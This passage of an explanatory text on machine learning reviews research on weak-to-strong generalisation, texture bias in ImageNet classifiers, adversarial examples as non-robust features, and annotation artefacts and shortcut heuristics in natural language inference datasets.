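Here "ceiling" is the accuracy of the large model trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that only matches its teacher has recovered none of it.

On 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the ceiling. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest teachers, but sometimes more than 40% when teacher and student were closer in size. On reward modeling, students usually recovered about 10%, so with a teacher at 60% and a ceiling of 75%, the student would reach only 61.5%. The correct labels for reward modeling were people's preferences,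 so even a student that recovered the whole gap would be predicting what people like, including any preference for flattery.

The results on language tasks are evidence against the simplest form of the argument about copying. This is a structural conflict, because a perfect copy of the teacher has the lowest possible error on the teacher's labels, yet the student ended up closer to the truth than the teacher. Burns and colleagues suggest that the large model already represents the task well from reading so much text, so the labels only need to indicate which task it is. In the terms of the vault example, inductive bias favoured the translator strongly enough to outweigh some of the teacher's mistakes.

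But the students agreed with the teacher more often than the teacher was right, so they must have copied some of its mistakes. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy on the correct labels often rose early in training and then fell as it fitted the teacher more closely. Stopping at the peak would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires the correct labels. The researchers expect that with unlimited training data, this simple method would produce a perfect copy of the teacher and a PGR of zero.

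The student copied the teacher less when the loss included a term that rewarded it for being confident in its own answers, even when the teacher disagreed. For the smallest teacher and the largest student, this term raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It made small students slightly worse, and no method tested worked in every setting. In follow-up experiments by EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open language models, a version of this term was the only change that showed possible signs of consistent improvement. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) warns that directly imitating a weaker model can hold a strong student back and damage abilities it already has. It instead trains the student on the difference between two weaker models, one of which is better at the task.

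Theoretical work since 2023 has tried to explain when a student improves on its teacher. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) finds that the gain is roughly equal to the student's disagreement with the teacher's labels. This holds only under certain conditions, because the student's changes can also introduce errors. If a teacher gets 70 of 100 questions right and the student changes ten of the answers, the student scores 80 if every change corrects an error, but only 72 if six changes correct errors and four introduce new ones. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the advantages that earlier theories gave the student, such as a larger capacity or stopping before it has absorbed the teacher's errors, and examines whether the student needs any of them. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via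 Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that in an idealised two-layer network, the student's error can scale as the square of the teacher's, so reducing the teacher's error tenfold reduces the student's a hundredfold. It also identifies conditions under which the student does not improve at all.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes one theory, in which the student improves when it cannot fit the teacher's mistakes. Consistent with this, students in early experiments by Burns and colleagues generalised better when the errors were harder to imitate. Human errors may be easier to imitate than those of a small network. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that future models will probably have good internal representations of human behaviour, while their own students may have had nothing comparable for the small models that taught them. They also point out that their students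 had been trained on a great deal of text by people who could already do these tasks. A model that has to go beyond human ability would have no such examples.

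## Image features that predict the label but mean nothing to people

People rarely disagree about whether a photograph shows a cat, so the labels in a large photograph collection are much more reliable than opinions about which answer is helpful. A network can still match those labels by using features that people mostly ignore, such as the texture of fur, or features that people cannot see. Many of these features also predict the label on photographs outside the training data, which makes it harder to say what is wrong with using them.

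### Cats with elephant skin

Researchers have trained many image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. To find out what such networks learn, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 images, across 16 categories, in which shape and texture conflict. They used software that redraws one picture in the style of another, for example by filling a cat's outline with elephant skin. They built the images only from pictures that all four of their test networks had classified correctly.

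Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer. The researchers then set aside every answer that matched neither cue and calculated the share of the rest that followed the shape:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The four networks scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16). Given the cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 assigned "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%.

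One possible reason is that texture is enough to do well on ImageNet. The researchers tested this with a version of ResNet-50 that combines evidence from many 9-by-9-pixel patches but cannot use their arrangement. They also made a copy of ImageNet in which each photograph has the style of a randomly chosen painting. This kept most of the shapes but made texture useless for predicting the class. The table shows how often the right class was among a network's top five answers.

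| Network and training images | Ordinary photographs | Restyled photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 92.9% | 16.4% |
| ResNet-50, restyled | 82.6% | 79.0% |
| Small patches only, ordinary | 70.0% | 1.4% |
| Small patches only, restyled | 10.9% | 10.0% |

A network can reach 70% accuracy on ordinary photographs using only small patches, without recognising any outline. After training on restyled images, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. Its architecture had not changed, so the preference for texture came largely from the data. The retrained network was also more robust to most kinds of distortion, such as added noise, but less robust to blurring.

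The retrained network scored ten points lower on ordinary photographs, even though it had started from weights learned on them. Training on both kinds of image and then fine-tuning on ordinary ones removed this gap. The network's first answer was then right for 76.7% of photographs, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. This doesn't prove that a shape-based rule can match a texture-based one on ImageNet, because texture again helped predict the label in the last stage of training.

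Recent work disputes what the conflict images measure. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) points out that the "texture" in these images also includes colour and pieces of outline, and *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows examples where the texture object's outlines are still visible. If the "texture" of a clock includes a recognisable clock face, a network that answers "clock" may be using shape. The people in the experiment may also have matched outlines to the icons they had to click on.

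*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) still describes networks such as ResNet-50 as favouring texture on 70–80% of trials. But in the original test images, the conflicting texture also fills the background. Removing it there raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on restyled images had. Some of the rise in shape bias from 22% to 81% after that training may therefore have come from learning to ignore the background, without learning much more about shape. The same doubt applies to newer methods that use this score, including the one in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025). A high shape bias in a recent model is therefore weak evidence that it recognises objects as people do.

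### Changes too small to see

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered to make a model give a wrong answer. Unlike texture, the alteration is often invisible. In a demonstration by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, a network recognised a panda in one picture but classified an altered version that looked identical to people as a gibbon.

The usual attack works like training, except that it changes the image instead of the network. It calculates how each pixel affects the loss for a chosen wrong label, then adjusts all the pixels slightly to lower that loss. It repeats this many times, scaling the total change back whenever it exceeds a fixed limit, ε.

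Many researchers regarded adversarial examples as faults in the networks, caused by overfitting or by the strange geometry of inputs with thousands of dimensions. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that attacks often work by changing patterns that really do predict the label. They define a feature f as any function that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

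E[y·f(x)] > 0

A useful feature is robust if the correlation stays positive when an attacker may add the most damaging change δ within the limit:

E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] > 0

A useful feature is non-robust if the attacker can make this average negative.

A pattern too faint for people to see can still predict the label, as an invented example shows. Suppose grey images of cats and dogs measure 50 by 50 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1. In cat images, half of the pixels, scattered in a fixed pattern, are brighter than average by 0.01 and the other half are darker by 0.01. Dog images have the reverse. Each pixel also varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, which hides the pattern from anyone looking at the picture. Adding up the pixels that are brighter in cats, subtracting the rest and dividing by 2,500 gives about +0.01 for cats and −0.01 for dogs, with a standard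 deviation of only 0.005. The sign of the result therefore identifies the animal in 97.7% of images. An attacker who shifts every pixel by 0.02 against the pattern lowers that figure to 2.3% and changes the feature's correlation with the label from 0.89 to −0.89. This shift is about five of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file and would barely affect the outline of an ear.

Whether a feature is robust depends on which changes to an image people count as small. Ilyas and colleagues study a simplified problem with two classes, each following a bell-shaped distribution. They prove that vulnerability in this setting comes from a mismatch between the attacker's measure of distance and the one implied by the data.

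### Removing the features that people cannot see

Ilyas and colleagues tested their explanation by building new training sets from CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. They started with adversarial training, which discourages a network from using non-robust features by training it on the most damaging permitted version of each image.

They then used the adversarially trained network to make a "robust" dataset. For each original image, they altered an unrelated image until it produced nearly the same activations in the network's last internal layer, then gave it the original's label. Features that the network did not use still came from the unrelated image, so they gave no information about the label. As a control, they repeated the process with an ordinary network.

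In the table, ε is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. A change of 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image moves each value by about two brightness levels.

| Training | Normal images | Attack, ε = 0.25 | Attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, on the robust dataset | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
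| Ordinary, on the control dataset | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

A network trained in the ordinary way on the robust dataset classified 48.2% of images correctly under the smaller attack, compared with 4.5% for a network trained the same way on the original dataset. The vulnerability therefore depends partly on the training data. But the new network was still far less robust than the adversarially trained one.

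### A training set with the wrong labels

In the more surprising dataset, almost every image would look mislabelled to a person. Ilyas and colleagues took each image, chose a target class, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and then labelled it with that class. In one version they chose the target at random. In the other they always used the next class in the list, so every dog was labelled "frog" and every frog "horse". They trained new networks on these images and tested them on normal, correctly labelled photographs.

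| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Nine groups of ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 results are easier to interpret because the dataset's ten classes are equally common, so guessing gives 10% accuracy. In the nine ImageNet groups, by contrast, dogs account for 118 of the 203 classes.

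The version with a fixed shift is the stronger test because a network that learned from visible shapes would call a dog a "frog" and get nearly every normal photograph wrong. If it instead learned to associate the faint frog patterns added by the attack with "frog", it could recognise normal frogs. The network scored 43.7%, so these patterns occur in normal photographs and predict the label there. They also influenced training even though visible shapes predicted the training labels perfectly well.

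In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran describes a consequence of this result. If the attack moves every image towards a neighbouring class but the original labels stay in place, the network should learn to associate the neighbouring class's features with the original label. The training photographs would look ordinary and have correct labels, but Nakkiran calculates that the trained network would mistake 43.7% of normal images for a neighbouring class.

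### Six comments and a reply

The online journal Distill published six comments on the paper in August 2019, and the researchers answered them in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). Several commenters repeated or extended the experiments, and the debate was mostly about what the results meant.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found a weakness in the version with random labels. An attack towards "frog" may add faint visible frog features, and a network can learn from these when the labels are otherwise unrelated to the images. After training on this dataset, a simple classifier that could use only ten robust features scored 23.5% on normal CIFAR-10 images, so robust features could explain a good part of the original 63.3%. (Goh compares his figure with 88%, the original paper's result for the ImageNet animals.) On the dataset with the fixed shift,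 the same classifier scored 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so leakage cannot explain the result there.

Wallace objected that the second network was learning from the first. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019), he trained a model on unaltered images with entirely wrong labels, and it still did well on the original test set. A model's errors contain information about what it has learned, and another model trained on those errors can recover some of it. Engstrom's group accepted this description but denied that it weakened their claim. Suppose a mediocre classifier labels anything on a green background "frog". A second network trained on its mistakes will learn to associate green with frogs, and will recognise some real frogs because they are often photographed against green backgrounds. If the first network had relied on a pattern unrelated to the true labels, the second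 would have learned nothing that helped on normal images.

Nakkiran showed that such quirks exist too. He changed the attack to fool one network while ten others, trained separately on the same task, still gave the right answer. His altered images fooled the intended network about 99% of the time but almost never fooled a newly trained one. He then repeated the experiment with the fixed shift, using both the usual attack and his own, and limiting either the change to each pixel or the total change to the image.

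| Attack used to make the training set | Correct class on normal images | Next class on normal images |
|---|---|---|
| Usual attack, limit per pixel | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, limit per pixel | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Usual attack, limit on total change | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, limit on total change | 2.8% | 70.8% |

With his attack, the new network learned the visible shapes and labeled dogs as "frogs", so the alterations had contained almost no useful pattern. Even the usual attack gave mixed results, and under the per-pixel limit the network relied on visible shapes more often than on faint patterns. Whether a network relies on shapes or faint patterns in this experiment therefore depends on how the attacker makes the images.

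He also constructed a problem with no non-robust features, by any definition he considered reasonable. The images were nearly all black or all white, and 10% of the labels were wrong. The network was robust after one pass through the training data, but overfitting then made it vulnerable. Once it had memorised the wrong labels, changing each pixel by 0.01 was enough to reverse its answer on almost every test image, although the best simple rule would have withstood changes of 0.9.

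Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing faults like overfitting would not be enough to eliminate them. Nakkiran's results support this more modest claim but count against a literal reading of the paper's title.

The experimental evidence for predictive but invisible patterns is stronger than the formal definition of a non-robust feature. Nakkiran calls the definition vacuous because, for any robust feature, one can construct a non-robust one that gives the same values on all the natural data. Goh showed that a mixture of a useful, robust feature and a useless, fragile one can also fit the definition. Engstrom and colleagues answered that such mixtures could not have produced the 43.7%, since the useful part would still have pointed to the class the image visibly showed.

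### Whether other learning methods find them

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, proposed a stricter test because they expected a truly useful feature to help many kinds of learning. They made datasets containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features. They then trained networks on these datasets with supervised learning and with three methods that do not use labels: recognising altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden parts of an image, and removing added noise. Finally, they trained a simple classifier on each network's internal representation and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained from natural images.

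On CIFAR-10, the robust features had a relative score of at least 0.791 with every method, while the non-robust features scored as low as 0.307. If natural images gave 80% accuracy, a score of 0.307 would mean about 25%, which is poor but still above guessing. Similarly, adversarial examples usually fooled other supervised networks, even ones with different architectures, but rarely fooled networks trained by a different method. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

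The experiment shows that these patterns are less general than fur or ears, but it doesn't contradict the claim by Ilyas and colleagues that the patterns predict labels. Training without labels is unlikely to preserve a faint pattern that is mainly useful for predicting them. The researchers had also extracted the features from supervised networks, which gave supervised learning an advantage.

Li and colleagues also questioned the robust dataset, and their results show that the data alone do not make a network robust. At ε = 0.5, a stronger set of attacks reduced a supervised network's accuracy to about 19%, close to the 21.9% in the original paper. But under a different and generally larger attack, a network trained with one of the four methods was right on only 0.23% of images.

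### When "spurious" does not mean false

Researchers often call unintended features spurious. The hospital markings in the chest X-ray studies were spurious in a strong sense, because their link to pneumonia did not hold at the next hospital. The faint patterns in CIFAR-10, by contrast, predict the labels of new photographs from the same collection, so a network that uses them has learned something true about the data. They are spurious only in that they are not part of what people mean by "frog". They might still fail on images from elsewhere, because a different camera or compression method could remove them.

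Giving up such features can also make a model less accurate. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images from 95.3% to 90.8%, which resembles the structural conflict in the 95% version of the cow example. Part of the loss may come from having too few images, since a network that must ignore some of the information in each image needs more images. Ilyas and colleagues also describe problems in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust rule exists, but ordinary training finds an equally accurate rule that is fragile.

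People can make some sense of adversarial images, so "mean nothing to people" is also slightly too strong. Cameron Buckner reviews the evidence in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020). In a study by Zhou and Firestone, people guessed which labels a computer would give to adversarial images and did much better than chance. Zhou and Firestone suggest that networks may capture what an image looks like without having learned to separate this from what it shows, whereas a person can see that a cloud looks like a dog and still know it is a cloud.

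### Artefacts and alien patterns

Buckner argues that the debate between "real pattern" and "noise" leaves out artefacts, which are regular patterns that an instrument creates when it interacts with the world. For example, the Doppler effect makes a train's horn seem to change pitch as it passes. Someone who doesn't know the cause will wrongly conclude that the horn itself is changing pitch, but a weather forecaster who understands the effect can use it to measure the speed of an approaching storm.

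Buckner's closest comparison with a network is a sum of smooth waves used to approximate a signal that jumps suddenly. The sum always overshoots near the jump, however many waves are added. The overshoot correctly shows where the jump is but gives the wrong height. In a heartbeat recording, it could help someone time the beats, but could cause a serious mistake if used to set a pacemaker's voltage. Non-robust features may likewise be useful for one purpose and dangerous for another, and Buckner thinks we need to know where they come from before we can tell which.

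He connects this with Goodman's puzzle about "green" and "grue". The philosopher W. V. Quine answered Goodman that evolution favoured ancestors who noticed features that supported reliable predictions, so we have some reason to trust the features that seem natural to us. Non-robust features are unnatural by this standard, because changing them doesn't affect our judgements. But Quine also expected that as science matured, scientists would abandon our inherited sense of similarity wherever other features predicted better. On that view, a network that finds reliable patterns we cannot perceive may be improving on our concepts.

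Some animals perceive patterns that people cannot. Many birds have four types of colour receptor where most people have three, and can see contrasts in plumage that are invisible to us. A biologist who ignored those contrasts might fail to understand why a mating display works. Buckner also speculates that networks predict how proteins fold by using complex patterns spread along the whole molecule. In a 2018 competition, DeepMind's AlphaFold system beat the best conventional models on 40 of 43 test proteins. If its success depended on patterns that people cannot grasp, discarding them to make the system easier to understand would have sacrificed too much accuracy.

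The case for keeping unintended features is strongest when the goal is prediction and researchers can check the predictions independently, for example by determining a protein's structure in the laboratory. It is much weaker for a system that reads road signs, because someone may deliberately alter the input and the right answer is whatever the sign means to drivers. Relying on these features also makes a model harder to explain. Ilyas and colleagues point out that an explanation that mentions only ears and tails will be incomplete if the network also uses patterns nobody can see.

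Buckner recommends applying many different learning methods to the same data to separate artefacts from patterns in the world. A feature that appears with all of them is less likely to be an artefact of any one method. Later experiments by Li and colleagues come close to this test, and by its standard many non-robust features look like artefacts of supervised training, though they may still be informative.

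Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes them to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by letting them overlap. If so, much of the problem would come from how networks store features, and removing misleading patterns from the data would not solve it. No one has found a reliable defence either. The International AI Safety Report of 2025 judged that a better understanding of models' internal workings had helped both attackers and defenders, and that neither side was clearly ahead.

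## Sentence-inference models that used clues left by annotators

Researchers paid people to write examples for two large collections of sentences. These writers left clues similar to the faint patterns in CIFAR-10's photographs, because they tended to write true sentences in one way and false ones in another.

In natural language inference, a model receives two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction), or might be either true or false (neutral). To build the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset, or SNLI, researchers showed online workers a photo caption and asked for three new sentences: one that was definitely true given the caption, one that might be true, and one that was definitely not true. This produced about 550,000 labelled pairs. MultiNLI, a later dataset of about 425,000 pairs, took its first sentences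 from more varied sources, such as fiction, letters and telephone calls.

One SNLI caption described a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. An annotator wrote a true sentence (there were at least three people on the dock), a possible one (the woman was selling the sticks to support her family), and a false one (she was not taking money for them). All three labels are correct, but the true sentence is vaguer than the caption, the possible one adds a motive, and the false one contains "not". Annotators followed the same patterns in many other pairs.

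### Guessing the label from one sentence

Two groups measured how much these habits reveal by training classifiers that never saw the first sentence. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used fastText, a simple program that counts words and pairs of neighbouring words. It scored 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% on MultiNLI. Always choosing the most common label would score about 35% on either dataset. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a neural network and got 69.0% on SNLI and 55.5% on MultiNLI. A program would score about 67% if clues revealed the label for half the sentences and it guessed among the three labels for the rest.

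Gururangan and colleagues call these clues annotation artefacts. True sentences often contained general words like "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", which workers could write in place of "dog", "guitar" and "beach". Neutral sentences had more details that the caption didn't settle, such as "tall" or "sad", and more reasons introduced by "because". Contradictions often contained "nobody", "no" or "never". Other common words in contradictions were "sleeping", which rules out nearly everything else a person in a photograph might be doing, and "cat", probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. "Nobody" appeared 52 times in the SNLI sentences that Poliak and colleagues counted, always in sentences labelled as contradictions.

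Sentence length was another clue. Half of the neutral sentences in SNLI had nine words or more, while 60% of the true ones had seven or fewer. The annotators' instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. For a sample caption about two dogs running through a field, one sample answer described the dogs as "animals outdoors" and another gave a reason why some puppies were running.

A classifier that sees only the second sentence can score well without relying on artefacts. Poliak and colleagues tested such a classifier on ten datasets, and on six it did better than always choosing the most common label. In one of the six, many second sentences said that something was sentient, and the classifier could correctly judge that experts are sentient and a campaign is not. That is knowledge about the world, but it has little to do with inferring one sentence from another. In a different dataset,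 the classifier seems to have relied on bad grammar, because automatic word replacement had often produced a sentence that was both false and ungrammatical.

To find out whether models that see both sentences use the clues, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test pairs into Easy ones, which fastText had classified correctly, and Hard ones, which it had not. The best of three existing models scored 93.4% on the Easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the Hard ones. The researchers conclude that such models rely heavily on the clues. Some of the gap may instead arise because the Hard pairs are more difficult to understand. A model that copied fastText's guesses would score 0% on the Hard pairs, so the best model must have learned a good deal more than the clues fastText used.

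Deleting the Easy pairs from the training data might not help. If researchers removed every contradiction containing "no", the remaining sentences with "no" would all be true or neutral, so the word would become a clue to those labels instead.

### Three rules of thumb and the HANS test

Some clues appear only when a model compares the two sentences. Workers often made a true sentence by deleting words from the first sentence. In SNLI, 8.8% of the true sentences used only words from the first sentence, compared with 0.2% of the others. Since the three labels are about equally common, a model that predicted "entailment" for all such pairs would be right for about 96% of them.

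*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a shifted test called HANS to detect models that use this rule or either of two narrower versions of it. A model using one of these rules accepts the second sentence if that sentence meets the condition in the first column. The examples show cases where the rules give the wrong answer.

| Condition | First sentence | Second sentence |
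|---|---|---|
| All its words appear in the first sentence | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| It is an unbroken run of words from the first | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| It is a complete clause or phrase in the first | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

The researchers call these the lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent heuristics. HANS has 30,000 pairs made from 30 sentence templates. Each heuristic gives the right answer on half of its pairs. The researchers chose nouns and verbs that fit together in any order, so a model could not succeed by rejecting absurd sentences such as "The book read the student".

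They trained four models on MultiNLI. All four scored between 93% and 100% on the HANS pairs where the rules work. The last three columns of the table give their accuracy on the pairs where the rules fail. HANS combines neutral and contradiction into one answer, "does not follow", so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | MultiNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
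| DA, which ignores word order | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM, which reads words in order | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN, which uses a grammatical tree | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT, pretrained on a large body of text | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

Scores this far below 50% mean that the models nearly always answered "follows". People also found HANS harder than MultiNLI, but they made mistakes about equally often on both kinds of pair. Online workers were right on 75% of the pairs where the second sentence follows and 77% of those where it does not. Three people with training in linguistics averaged 97% overall.

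Training on MultiNLI did little to discourage the rules. The lexical overlap rule is right for 2,158 training pairs and wrong for 261. Since the training set has 392,702 pairs, a model that got all 261 exceptions wrong would lose less than 0.07 percentage points of accuracy. In 133 of the exceptions, the first sentence contains a negation that the second lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could get these right with another shortcut, by treating the missing negation as a sign of contradiction.

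BERT probably had the grammatical information it needed but, like the small tank network, seems not to have used it. In other tests it had matched verbs to their subjects well, which requires telling subjects from objects. Yet on HANS it scored 0% on sentence pairs that differ only in swapping the subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

The researchers then added 30,000 new pairs built from the HANS templates to the training data. After this change, BERT scored close to 100% on every part of HANS, and its MultiNLI accuracy rose from 84.1% to 84.4%. Because BERT improved on HANS without losing accuracy on MultiNLI, its problem was closer to a tie between rules than to a structural conflict.

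The new pairs did not teach BERT grammar in general. When the researchers left out the templates in which a passive sentence implies the active one (for example, "The authors were supported by the tourists" implies "The tourists supported the authors"), BERT's accuracy on those pairs fell from 100% to 0%. The training data still contained passive sentences labeled "does not follow", and BERT had apparently learned to give all of them that label. On a separate dataset of comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another, the full set of extra pairs raised BERT's accuracy on false short sentences from 28% to 73%, but on false long ones only from 26% to 33%.

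### One hundred copies of BERT

If several rules fit MultiNLI almost equally well, chance may decide which one a model learns. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) tested this by fine-tuning 100 copies of BERT on MultiNLI. The copies started with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random starting weights of the small classifier on top and the order in which they saw the training examples.

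| Test | Lowest of 100 | Average | Highest of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 83.6% | about 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, lexical overlap rule fails | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Of these, subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Of these, passive turned into active | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The MultiNLI test had 9,815 pairs, so the formula given earlier gives a margin of about 1.4 percentage points around each score. The 100 copies' scores spanned only 1.2 points. The copies also agreed on many individual pairs, with all 100 right on 6,526 and all 100 wrong on 526. But when a pair swapped the doctor and the lawyer, one copy never detected the change in meaning, while another detected it two times in three. A developer who looked only at the MultiNLI results would reasonably conclude that the copies were interchangeable.

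This is underspecification within a single dataset, and D'Amour and colleagues' account of tied rules predicts the wide spread on HANS. Later work found the same thing in medical and other tasks. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many low points that training can reach about equally easily, so small chance differences determine where each copy ends up. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that another group later found that the copies that did relatively well on these pairs and the copies that failed lie in separate basins, meaning that a gradual change from one kind of copy to the other would pass through settings with a higher loss.

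However, all 100 copies failed on the passives, and none scored above 14% on the pairs where the subsequence rule fails. In the earlier experiment, BERT learned to handle both cases without losing accuracy on MultiNLI, so these shared failures don't suggest a structural conflict, as they normally would. The copies had the same pretrained weights and the same few counterexamples, and either could have caused the shared failures. McCoy and colleagues expect that repeating the pretraining as well would produce even more variation.

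### What more text and more varied examples changed

MultiNLI's wider range of sources weakened the artefacts but did not remove them. Models given only the second sentence scored about 13 points lower on MultiNLI than on SNLI, but still well above 35%.

More pretraining also helped. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) compared BERT with RoBERTa, a later model with nearly the same design, pretrained on about ten times as much text. After ordinary fine-tuning on MultiNLI, BERT scored about 52% on the whole of HANS, where always answering "follows" would score 50%. RoBERTa scored 74%. But the additional text did not protect RoBERTa from every shortcut. On online comments labelled as toxic or harmless, BERT had a worst-group accuracy of 59.0% and RoBERTa 55.7%, across 16 groups that each combined a label with one of eight identities mentioned in the comments.

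Developers can also use the clue-only classifier in training. In a method called product of experts, they train the main model alongside a second model that receives only the clues. The method multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the clue model gives the right label 90% and the other two 5% each. If the main model gives all three labels equal probability, the combined prediction for the right label is still 90%, so the loss is small and the main model learns little from that pair. If the clue model gives the right label only 5%, the loss is about 30 times as large, so the main model learns mostly from pairs like this one.

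With this method, BERT's HANS score rose to 63.8% and RoBERTa's to 78.0%. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still uses a clue model whose only input is the second sentence. Such a model cannot detect word overlap, which depends on both sentences, so the choice of clues limits what the method can correct.

Suppressing clues can lower the ordinary test score slightly. Suppose a model, judging by meaning alone, gives neutral and contradiction equal probability for a MultiNLI pair containing "never". If "never" is three times as common in contradictions as in neutral sentences, the best prediction is a 75% chance of contradiction, but a model that ignored the workers' habits would stay at 50%. The two methods in *UNMASK* that helped BERT most on HANS lowered its MultiNLI score by at most 1.2 points, so any structural conflict between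 suppressing clues and scoring well on the ordinary test is small.

### Which clues a model actually uses

A clue can be common in the training data without affecting a model's answers. Ravuru and Srivastava designed their method to find clues automatically and then test whether a particular model depends on them.

Ravuru and Srivastava first have a language model propose surface patterns from training examples without their labels, writing each pattern as a short program that returns true or false. They keep a pattern only if it is associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another. They then test whether the classifier still favours that label on examples where the pattern is present but the label is wrong. For the patterns that pass, GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern while preserving the relation between the sentences, and a different language model checks the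 edits. If the edits reliably lower the classifier's probability for the associated label, the researchers count the pattern as a shortcut that the classifier uses.

The method found ten patterns in MultiNLI, including three kinds of word overlap, negation in the second sentence, and sentence length. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa six. Neither used the pattern in which the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second contains "never" or "no", even though the odds of contradiction were ten times higher when it was present. So a strong correlation in the data was not enough to show that a model had learned the shortcut.

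As a control, the researchers used film reviews, where a word like "wonderful" predicts a positive label because it expresses the opinion the model is supposed to detect. None of the 13 patterns they could test counted as a shortcut. This result was correct, but the test was easy to pass, because an edit that removes "wonderful" and keeps the review positive has to leave or add other praise.

In a sample of 100 edits, 94 preserved the correct label. But an edit often removed several patterns together, so the measured effect of any one pattern may be too large. The method also misses any clue that a short program can't express, such as topic or style. The researchers tested only BERT and RoBERTa for use of the clues. They also found that length and formatting were related to which replies people preferred in a set of preference data for reward models, but they did not test whether any reward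 model relied on these patterns.

### Sentence patterns in larger language models

Modern language models learn from instructions on many subjects, and each subject tends to have its own typical phrasing. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied whether a model might identify the subject from a question's grammatical pattern instead of its meaning. In their opening example, a model that answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" may give the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech but makes no sense.

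To control the training data, the researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, on 21,606 statements built from Wikipedia facts. Each kind of fact, such as a person's birthplace or a book's genre, had its own grammatical pattern. The wording was neutral, such as "X is associated with Y", so that it would not reveal the subject. They then tested each model with a fact's own pattern and with patterns from other kinds of fact. The table gives the share of correct answers for the instruction-tuned models, with sizes in billions of adjustable numbers.

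| Wording of the test | 1B, own pattern | 1B, borrowed | 7B, own pattern | 7B, borrowed | 13B, own pattern | 13B, borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93% | 42% | 92% | 51% | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 91% | 40% | 91% | 43% | 93% | 42% |
| Opposites | 90% | 41% | 90% | 49% | 93% | 56% |
| Random words | 24% | 25% | 22% | 27% | 13% | 24% |
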